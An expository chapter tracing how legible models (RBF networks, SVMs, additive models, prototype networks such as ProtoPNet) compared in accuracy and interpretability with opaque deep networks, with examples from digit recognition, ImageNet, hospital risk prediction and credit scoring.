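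They also expected the usual scheme of one output unit per character to work poorly with more than a few dozen characters, because each unit would have to stay off almost all the time, and it is hard to train logistic-type units to do that. Finally, an RBF unit responds only to a limited region, so the network could reject a smudge or half a letter because it was far from every prototype.

The simplest training objective minimizes the distance between the network's output and the right prototype. If the prototypes can move, a network can reach zero error on this objective by putting them all at one point and producing that point for every image. LeCun and colleagues avoided this by either keeping the prototypes fixed or adding a term that pushed the wrong ones away, much as LVQ does.

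A person could print the 84 numbers for a misread digit and see which squares came out wrong, but not why, because the convolutional layers that produced them were still opaque. The design worked well enough for NCR to build LeNet-5 into machines that read millions of bank checks a month.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The boundary depends only on the training examples at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, so deleting all the others would not move it. In *Support Vector Networks*, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik extended the method to classes that overlap. Their version allows examples inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary but penalizes them, and these are support vectors too.

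The boundary is flat, but it can lie in a space with far more dimensions than the data. Suppose a program takes a 400-pixel image of a digit and uses the products of all pairs of pixels as inputs. A flat boundary among these 80,200 products is a curved boundary among the pixels. The program never has to compute the products, because the SVM uses only the dot product of two examples, which multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. Squaring the dot product of two images gives the dot product of their (suitably scaled) lists of products. A function that provides such a shortcut is called a kernel.

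With a Gaussian kernel, the SVM computes

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/s²),

where xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on its class, and αᵢ is its weight. The sign of f(x) gives the answer. This is the equation of an RBF network with support vectors as its centres and αᵢyᵢ as its output weights. Given the four pump prototypes as training examples and a width of 0.3, the SVM keeps all four. The faulty ones have a weight of 1.04, the healthy ones −1.04, and b is zero. The reading (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.72, so it counts as a fault.

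The two designs choose their centres differently. Unlike clustering, the SVM takes the border between classes into account. It selects its centres from the training examples and finds their number and weights in the same calculation, which has a single best value.

### Typical centres against critical ones

*Comparing Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernels to Radial Basis Function Classifiers* (Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues, 1996) measured how much this choice of centres matters. The team included Poggio and Girosi as well as Vapnik, so both designs had expert advocates. The test used digits from envelopes mailed in Buffalo, New York, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. A hybrid system took its centres from the SVM but learned its output weights by backpropagation, as the RBF network did here.

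| System | Centres | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network | Averages from k-means | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid | Support vectors | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| SVM | Support vectors | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The SVM's better centres account for 1.8 points of the 2.5-point gap between it and the RBF network, and its better weights account for the other 0.7. For each digit, the RBF network had as many centres of that digit as the SVM, but it chose its centres from other digits by a different rule, so the two were not perfectly matched.

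A person can look at either kind of centre. A k-means centre is a blurred average of many digits, while a support vector is a digit that someone wrote. But support vectors are mostly borderline cases, such as a 5 that could pass for a 3. Schölkopf and colleagues contrasted the traditional view of centres as "templates" with the SVM's use of examples that are critical for the task. As with LVQ2 and tuned RBF networks, the more accurate system stored patterns that were less typical of their class.

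### Why support vector machines held the field around 2000

SVMs were very accurate even though nothing in their design was specific to images. LeCun and colleagues found this remarkable, and pointed out that an SVM would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Researchers could therefore apply SVMs to medical records or text with little redesign. SVMs were also easier to train than MLPs, whose results depended on their starting weights, learning rate and number of layers.

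Researchers also liked the theory. Vapnik had shown that a classifier's error on new data is, with high probability, at most its training error plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the method. A wide gap between the classes limits that flexibility, even in a space with very many dimensions. But the theory did not fully explain the results. Burges showed in a tutorial on SVMs that the VC dimension, a common measure of flexibility, can be infinite for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which would normally suggest poor performance on new data.

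The SVM and the RBF network were not much more legible than the MLP, whose hidden units were unreadable. The SVM on MNIST needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to recognize one digit, roughly as many as it would take to compare the digit with 18,000 stored images of 784 pixels. A faster version reached 1.1 per cent error with 650,000 operations, but it replaced the real support vectors with fewer, artificial ones. The RBF network had 1,000 centres, all of which could contribute to an answer.

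Neural networks were meanwhile losing favour. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026), machine learning researchers before 2012 widely regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Around that time, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is one of the few cases in which a demand for understanding held back an opaque network. But the reviewers wanted principles that engineers could reuse, rather than a trained system that its users could read.

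### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The annual ImageNet challenge tested LeCun and colleagues' prediction that neural networks would gain from larger training sets. It supplied about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, many as specific as a breed of dog. Each program could name five categories for a test photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if none of the five was correct. Allowing five guesses made the test fairer because a photograph may show several objects but have a label for only one.

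Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with the convolutional network now known as AlexNet. The ImageNet (2012) results page lists an error of 16.4 per cent for their entry that used only the supplied photographs, and 15.3 per cent for one that used extra training images. The best rival team had an error of 26.2 per cent. The 16.4 per cent came from averaging the predictions of five networks, but a single network had an error of only 18.2 per cent.

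*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with 60 million weights and 650,000 units. It has five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Depth mattered to the results, since removing any one convolutional layer made them worse, even though each held at most 1 per cent of the weights.

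Most of AlexNet's units used max(0, z) instead of the S-shaped function. It passes positive totals on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the unit's function at each layer. The logistic function's slope is at most 0.25, so five such layers multiply the signal by at most 0.001, before counting the effect of the weights. The slope of max(0, z) is 1 for every positive total. A smaller test network reached the same training error six times as fast with max(0, z) as with another S-shaped function.

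A network with 60 million weights could easily have memorized its training images, so the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, and on versions with altered colours. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training example, so that no unit can depend on particular other units being active.

Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, which were made for video games but suited convolution well. The network was too large for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of it on each. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve if they simply waited for faster processors and larger datasets.

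Only AlexNet's first layer was easy to read. Its 96 filters, printed as small pictures, show edges at various angles and blobs of colour. The last hidden layer describes each photograph with 4,096 numbers that have no evident meaning individually, but the distance between two descriptions reflects how similar the photographs' subjects are. For a photograph of an elephant, the closest training images were other elephants in various poses, although their pixels were very different. Prototype methods had always needed a space in which similar things are close together, and an opaque network had now learned one for photographs.

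### The systems that lost

Most of the systems that AlexNet beat used features that experts had designed by hand, followed by SVMs or similar linear classifiers. None of them was a legible network from the 1980s. The University of Oxford's entry was typical. It summarised small patches of a photograph by their colours and by the directions in which brightness changed, then recorded how these patches deviated from a mixture of 1,024 Gaussians fitted to typical patches.

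People had designed each of these steps for a reason they could explain, but the finished system was no easier to interpret than AlexNet. The Oxford system described each photograph with about 270,000 numbers and used a separate linear SVM for each of the 1,000 categories. Together, the SVMs had about 270 million weights, more than four times as many as AlexNet.

One entry, from a team at the French institute INRIA and Xerox's European research centre, did use prototypes. It represented each category by the average of its training images and assigned each photograph to the category with the nearest average. Like matrix LVQ, it learned from the labels how to measure distance. Its error was 36.2 per cent with one average per category and 34.5 per cent with a mixture of up to 20 prototypes per category.

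A separate entry from the same two institutions applied SVMs to features of the same kind and size, about 64,000 numbers per photograph, and had an error of 33.4 per cent, about one percentage point lower than with prototypes. With better features, about a million numbers per photograph, the SVM entry's error fell to 27.1 per cent, an improvement about six times as large as that from switching from prototypes to SVMs. In *Distance-Based Image Classification*, Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) found an even smaller difference on the 2010 ImageNet data, where the nearest-average classifier matched their SVM baseline. It could also learn a new category without retraining, by computing one more average. However, the averages were lists of abstract features, so a person could not have recognised a dog in one.

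### How quickly the field changed

The table shows the lowest error in the main classification contest. The 2012 figure excludes entries that used extra training data. A trained person gets about 5 per cent wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning system | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features with an SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features with SVMs | 25.8% |
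| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, convolutional | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, convolutional | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, convolutional | 2.25% |

Hand-designed systems had stopped improving by the time AlexNet arrived. The best of them had an error rate of 25.8 per cent in 2011 and 26.2 per cent in 2012, though on different versions of the dataset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 and almost all teams in 2014 used deep convolutional networks. ImageNet's organisers ended the classification contest after 2017. On MNIST, the best methods now classify about 99.87 per cent of digits correctly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026).

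The rest of machine learning followed within a few years. Bao and colleagues traced the careers of more than 5,000 researchers and found that leading conferences increasingly favoured deep learning over older statistical methods. Researchers who had succeeded before 2012 were slower to change, and after that year those who stayed closest to their earlier topics tended to have less influence on later work. The expertise that lost value was mostly in statistical methods such as SVMs, which had overtaken RBF networks in the 1990s.

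## Medicine and lending, where legible models kept a place

Hospitals and lenders keep much of their data in tables with named columns, such as age, blood pressure or months since the last missed payment. A model of such data starts with variables that people already understand, so it has less need to learn its own features than an image network does. Doctors and lenders also have strong reasons to want a readable model, because a wrong prediction can kill a patient and US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

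The legible models still used in medicine and lending are mostly additive models. They come from statistics and contain no prototypes, but they compete with opaque networks on the same data, and some recent versions are neural networks.

### How additive models work

A generalized additive model (GAM) has one graph for each variable. To make a prediction, the program reads a score off each graph and adds up the scores. For the probability p of an event such as death, the equation is

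ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where fᵢ is the graph for variable xᵢ and b is a constant. The left-hand side is the log odds, which is 0 when p is 50 per cent and rises by 1 whenever the odds grow 2.7 times. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line.

A GAM can't solve the pump problem from the first section. Suppose low temperature scores A, high temperature B, low pressure C, and high pressure D. The two kinds of healthy pump then score A + C and B + D, and the two kinds of faulty pump score A + D and B + C. Both pairs have the same total, A + B + C + D, so the faulty pumps can't both score higher than both healthy ones.

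A GA²M solves this by adding terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which depend on two variables at once. A program can print each term as a heat map, and the pump's map would show high risk in two opposite corners. A term for five variables is hard to draw, so the model has none and misses any pattern that depends on five variables at once.

The best-known current version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research. It divides each variable into ranges and learns a score for each range, so each graph looks like a staircase. Training starts with flat graphs. For each variable in turn, the program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using that variable alone, and adds a fraction of the result to the variable's graph. After many rounds, it looks for the pairs of variables that best explain the remaining errors. Boosted-tree programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost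 also correct errors tree by tree, but each tree can combine many variables, and nobody can read the hundreds of trees that result.

Neural additive models, which Gao and colleagues include in their survey, replace each staircase with a small neural network that receives only one variable. The weights of these networks are as unreadable as those of any other, but because each network has one input and one output, a single graph shows everything it does.

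### One patient's risk as a sum

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It learned from 195,901 patients, with 3,956 variables for each. The table breaks down one patient's score. The paper gives the six individual terms and the final probability, and the other rows are calculated from these.

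| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting score, equal to the average risk of 8.9 per cent | −2.32 |
| 40 hospital stays in total | +0.31 |
| 19 stays in the last 12 months | +0.30 |
| 10 stays in the last 6 months | +0.28 |
| 4 stays in the last 3 months | +0.21 |
| Large doses of amoxicillin, an antibiotic | +0.20 |
| Large doses of verapamil, a heart drug | +0.19 |
| The other 4,450 terms together | +3.46 |
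| Total, equal to a risk of 93 per cent | +2.63 |

A doctor can see at once that this patient keeps returning to hospital, probably with an infection and heart disease. But the six largest terms account for only 30 per cent of the difference between this patient and an average one. The rest comes from a long list of smaller terms that few doctors would read in full, although Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient.

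### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

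Another model in the project consisted of readable rules. According to one of them, patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept their death rate low. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger. Those with asthma had received intensive care too, so learning the rule would have improved a model's test score.

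The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving out the asthma variable, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, giving up accuracy for a model they could read.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They could see the asthma pattern among the model's 56 terms, along with two similar ones. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients got care sooner. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the original network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had noticed,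 because the rule-based system had not learned it. People can therefore use a readable model to find a problem in an opaque one only if both models have learned it.

An expert can repair the GA²M by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it to show a higher risk. The expert has to use medical judgement to decide how much higher, because the data can't show what happens to pneumonia patients with asthma who don't get intensive care.

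The table gives the AUC of each method on both of the hospital tasks.

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The legible GA²M was the most accurate model on one task and tied for first on the other. Caruana and colleagues did not retrain a neural network, but they mention that earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would make those networks about as accurate as the GA²M. They report no additive model for the other pneumonia dataset, where the networks had beaten logistic regression by 0.09.

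### The FICO challenge

In April 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO (2018) announced a public contest, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It supplied about 10,000 anonymized applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 variables each. Entrants had to predict whether each applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their model's predictions. For several variables, FICO also asked for monotonicity, meaning the predicted risk may move in only one direction as the variable increases. For example, a longer credit history should never make an applicant look riskier.

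Rudin was on a team that entered a legible neural network. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe ten hidden units, each receiving only one to four related variables, such as those about missed payments. Each unit outputs a probability of default based on those variables alone, and the output unit combines the ten probabilities.

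One hidden unit uses only the "external risk estimate", a summary of other risk markers in which higher values mean lower risk. The unit scores applicants as follows.

| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points, which the unit converts into a risk of 81.9 per cent. Training sets the size of each step between rows but can't reverse its direction, so a better estimate never raises the risk.

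The team's later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), compares the model's accuracy with that of standard methods. The team ran each standard method once on the original variables and once on variables cut into ranges, as in the table above.

| Method | Original variables | Variables cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| The team's legible network | – | 73.8% |
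| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| MLP with one hidden layer of logistic units | 68.4% | 73.1% |

The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between test sets, which was about two points. Preparing the variables made more difference than choosing the model. XGBoost should not have needed this preparation, because decision trees learn their thresholds from the data. Its gain suggests it had overfitted the original variables, and more careful tuning might have raised its score.

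The contest winners, from IBM, entered a legible model, a short set of if-then rules. Rudin's team also entered a legible model and received a separate award. FICO judged the explanations partly by how useful they were to a data scientist who had not seen the prediction, and by how long they took to read. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, which summarises an essay by Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin, gives a popular version of the story in which the contest asked for a black box with an explanation, and only one team broke the rules by sending a model that needed none. *A Holistic Approach* criticises the IBM rules for ignoring most of an applicant's credit history and for answering only yes or no. Their accuracy was 71.1 per cent, but their AUC was 0.62, against 0.81 for the model from Rudin's team.

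### Rudin's thesis

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Rudin claims that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful, and that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

One argument that legible models can match opaque ones is that a dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. This argument is most plausible when the outcome is hard to predict. Whether someone defaults on a loan depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that don't appear in credit files, so every method soon reaches the same limit on accuracy.

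Rudin also argues that legibility can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model's results can find mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It is based on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three machine-learned rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The long questionnaire also makes errors likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of 130-entry forms will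 contain at least one error. However, COMPAS is weak evidence about opaque networks, because experts designed it by hand. Rudin says it might well be interpretable if its owner published it.

Rudin argues that attaching an explanation to a black box is not enough. An explanation that always matched the model would be a legible copy of it, making the original unnecessary, while one that matches it 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review by Rudin and colleagues, adds that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones, because doctors can't follow the reasoning and combine it with their own.

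### Who made the variables meaningful

Chen and colleagues concede that the thesis covers only problems where people have already defined meaningful variables. They chose a legible model because each of FICO's 23 variables was already interpretable, so the algorithm did not have to construct a representation. The individual pixels of a photograph are not interpretable in this way, and the ImageNet results show how much accuracy depended on learning a representation from them.

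The team's network is legible from its inputs onwards, but one of those inputs, the external risk estimate, is the output of another scoring system. An applicant can see that a value of 33 adds 1.799 points, but not how that system calculated the 33.

### Misreading a readable model

Readers can easily mistake a legible graph for a statement about causes. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance, but they can't rule out an accident of the data. They warn that the model records only correlations, and that adding or removing one variable can change the graphs of others. This can happen when variables overlap, as they do for the patient with 40 hospital stays. A stay last month counts in four rows of the table, so no single row gives its effect.

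How to read the model's graphs also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The same model needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose treatment, and the graphs don't show which use the model suits.

Experiments suggest that legibility can make people worse at catching a model's errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

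### What the law asks for

US regulations require lenders to send an adverse-action notice, which tells an applicant why the lender refused credit. FICO acknowledges that lenders who use AI therefore need explanations for the AI's decisions. But a notice concerns a single decision, and a lender can write one while using an opaque model, by working out afterwards which variables lowered the applicant's score most. The credit bureau Equifax and the bank Wells Fargo have developed proprietary systems that they present as explainable.

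Explanations of this kind can be unhelpful. *A Holistic Approach* gives the example of a consumer whose credit report praises low credit use but warns that having fewer than five open accounts may look risky. The consumer can't tell whether to open another account, because the formula is secret. With an additive model whose graphs were published, anyone could look up how each change would affect the score.

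Chen and colleagues also complain that a lender may refuse one person for having "too many accounts open" and accept another with just as many. This can happen with an additive model too, if the second person scores better on other variables. But in a plain GAM, the accounts lower both people's scores by the same number of points, whereas in an opaque model they may lower one person's score a lot and the other's hardly at all.

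The law has some influence on the models themselves. *A Holistic Approach* describes monotonicity as a legal requirement for lending models as well as an aid to interpretation. But engineers can also impose monotonicity on hundreds of boosted trees without making the model easier to read.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Rudin reads it as requiring an explanation rather than an interpretable model, and says it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate or complete. Rudin therefore proposed banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Current law, as these sources describe it, requires reasons for individual decisions,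 which lenders can give while still using opaque models.

### Tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Rudin later put the thesis more strongly, writing in slides for a talk hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that most machine learning methods, including very simple models, are equally accurate on tabular data. Recent benchmarks contradict this.

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. They ran the EBM with settings its own developers had proposed. They ranked methods by Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91 per cent of the time. The ratings in the table date from October 2026 and come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which lists them for 99 methods. The last column converts each rating into the expected share of wins against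 the EBM.

| Method | Type | Elo | Wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 97% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 70% |
| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | Voting trees | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | Additive, straight lines | 988 | 18% |

The EBM still beats random forests more often than not, as the GA²M did in 2015, but it usually loses to well-tuned boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls its accuracy comparable to XGBoost's. That is true at default settings, where the EBM is rated 1,192 and XGBoost 1,209, but after tuning the EBM is rated 1,220 and XGBoost 1,336. The EBM does worst at predicting quantities, such as prices, where CatBoost is expected to beat it 89 per cent of the time.

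Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues also list how far each method's error is from the best achieved on the same dataset, which implies that the EBM has very roughly 5 per cent more error than CatBoost. A hospital might reasonably accept that much extra error for a model it can check. Erickson and colleagues also left each dataset unchanged and note that better variables could change the ranking. Rudin's argument is about what people can achieve when they keep improving the variables, which no benchmark with fixed data tests.

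The foundation models are a bigger challenge to the thesis. Each is a large neural network trained on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows to predict the missing labels without further training. In June 2025 these models led only on small datasets. By May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported a rating of 1,660 for its model on classification tasks, against 1,412 for CatBoost. The model needed about 2.4 seconds of preparation per 1,000 rows, while tuning CatBoost took 23 minutes. Choosing an additive model now means giving up more accuracy than it did when Caruana and colleagues made their comparison.

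Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that foundation models with quite different designs all reach their answers through simple comparisons of similarity. In effect, they predict a new patient's outcome from the most similar labelled patients, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. A program could perhaps show a doctor those patients, but the doctor still couldn't see why the network treated them as similar, because it compares patients by learned features that nobody has named.

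## Prototype and concept layers inside deep networks

Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of deep networks while making the last steps of each decision legible. Some designs compare the network's learned features with prototypes. Others turn the features into scores for human-named concepts, such as "black wings", and base the answer on those scores. Both kinds have come within a few percentage points of ordinary networks in accuracy, but it is less clear that people can rely on their explanations.

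### How ProtoPNet recognizes a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known prototype design, the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. A convolutional network first turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a seven-by-seven grid. Each cell holds several hundred numbers that describe one part of the photograph.

The program then compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species. Each prototype is a list of numbers that represents part of a bird, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. If d is the distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is

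ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. Only the best-matching cell counts. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The last step is a linear one in which the program computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarity scores for each species. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had similarity scores of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. The program can show each prototype beside the part of the photograph that matched it.

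Training has three stages. First, backpropagation adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The objective penalizes wrong answers and, much as in LVQ, pulls each photograph's closest cell towards a prototype of the right species and pushes cells away from prototypes of other species. Second, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype has a corresponding real picture, which LVQ2 could not guarantee. Third, the program adjusts the final weights and shrinks those that count a resemblance to one species as evidence against another.

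### The cost in accuracy

The table gives the percentage of test birds that each network identified, with and without the prototype layer. The photographs were cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

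Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks, the oldest designs, and lowered that of the other four by between 0.3 and 3.5 points. The best network without prototypes beat the best one with them by 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues also added up the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8 per cent, close to the best systems of the time. But combining ordinary networks usually improves accuracy too, as it did for AlexNet, so comparing single networks is fairer.

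The last layers of ProtoPNet are a radial basis function network whose centres are parts of images, as Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. They count LeNet-5, with its hand-drawn output prototypes, as the first deep network of this type. Chen and colleagues, who designed ProtoPNet, instead related it to nearest-neighbour methods and to older systems that matched image patches to a list of "visual words".

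In ProtoPNet, as in RBF networks, a large weight can make a poor match count for more than a good one. In PIP-Net, a successor from 2023, the average weight is 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. The same degree of similarity therefore counts about 1.6 times as much for the blue jay, which the matching pictures alone do not show.

### When similar patches look different to people

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" works only if the network's similarity scores agree with human judgement. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this agreement in two ways in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

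They first added noise to photographs of birds to make a prototype match the wrong place. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is too little for a person to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received. The network still named the right species, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

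For the second test, they compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. When they gave these networks the uncompressed version of a test photograph, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two versions looked nearly the same. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species. The networks' explanations showed only pictures of bird parts, with no sign that compression mattered.

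The JPEG result is more worrying because anyone who collects images from several sources could create the problem by accident, whereas the noise in the first test had to be designed. Hoffmann and colleagues were most concerned about medical scans, where a strange match is harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

Other researchers have tried to make the prototypes clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a report on whether a match depends on traits such as colour or shape. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several image patches for each prototype, so that a viewer might notice that all of them share a shade of blue. Several prototypes also often settle on the same part of the bird. *This Looks Distinctly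 Like That* (2026) uses a geometric constraint to keep them apart, because training for accuracy tends to override milder penalties. *OPAL* (2026) replaces the three training stages with one.

Saralajew and colleagues redesigned the final step so that the presence or absence of each part counts as evidence, with shares that add up to 1 for each class, so no weight can grow without limit. However, they say that calling deep prototype networks interpretable is misleading, because an opaque network still determines which inputs are close together. They consider such a network "partially interpretable" at best.

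Even with these repairs, the network and people still judge similarity differently. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) calls this problem unresolved. It shows the network ProtoTree giving similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 out of 1 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. Some newer designs, including PIP-Net, no longer tie each prototype to a training image and use dot products instead of distances, which makes their prototypes much the same as the filters of an ordinary convolutional network.

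### LVQ on top of learned features

Kohonen's methods were part of larger networks long before ProtoPNet. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen's counterpropagation network fed the output of a self-organizing map into a layer of weighted sums. *The LVQ-based Counter Propagation Network* (Kaden, Schubert and colleagues) describes it as an early prototype layer, but its map learned without any information about the task. Their 2021 version uses prototypes in both layers and trains them together.

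Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl, in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, found a way to visualize the prototypes that LVQ learns from a deep network's features. They used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. LVQ places its prototypes among the compressed images, and the second half of the autoencoder turns them into pictures. When one class contained both 0s and 1s but had only one prototype, the prototype's picture was a blend of the two digits. With two prototypes, each digit got its own, even though the labels didn't distinguish them. The system told 2s from 3s with a modest 94.9 per cent accuracy, whereas LeNet-5 had classified all ten digits with 99.05 per cent accuracy in 1998.

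Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, store each prototype as an image. It starts as a training image, and LVQ training adjusts its pixels to improve the decisions of a deep network whose weights stay fixed. They compared this method with two ordinary last layers on the same features, using CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet categories).

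| Last layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| Linear SVM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| LVQ, one prototype per class | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |

Replacing the last layer with prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly, as Mensink and colleagues had found with hand-designed features in 2013. But these were small networks on fairly easy tasks, and being able to print a prototype as a picture doesn't necessarily mean people can interpret it. Training may have changed its pixels in ways that affect the network's output but are invisible to a person, like the noise in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

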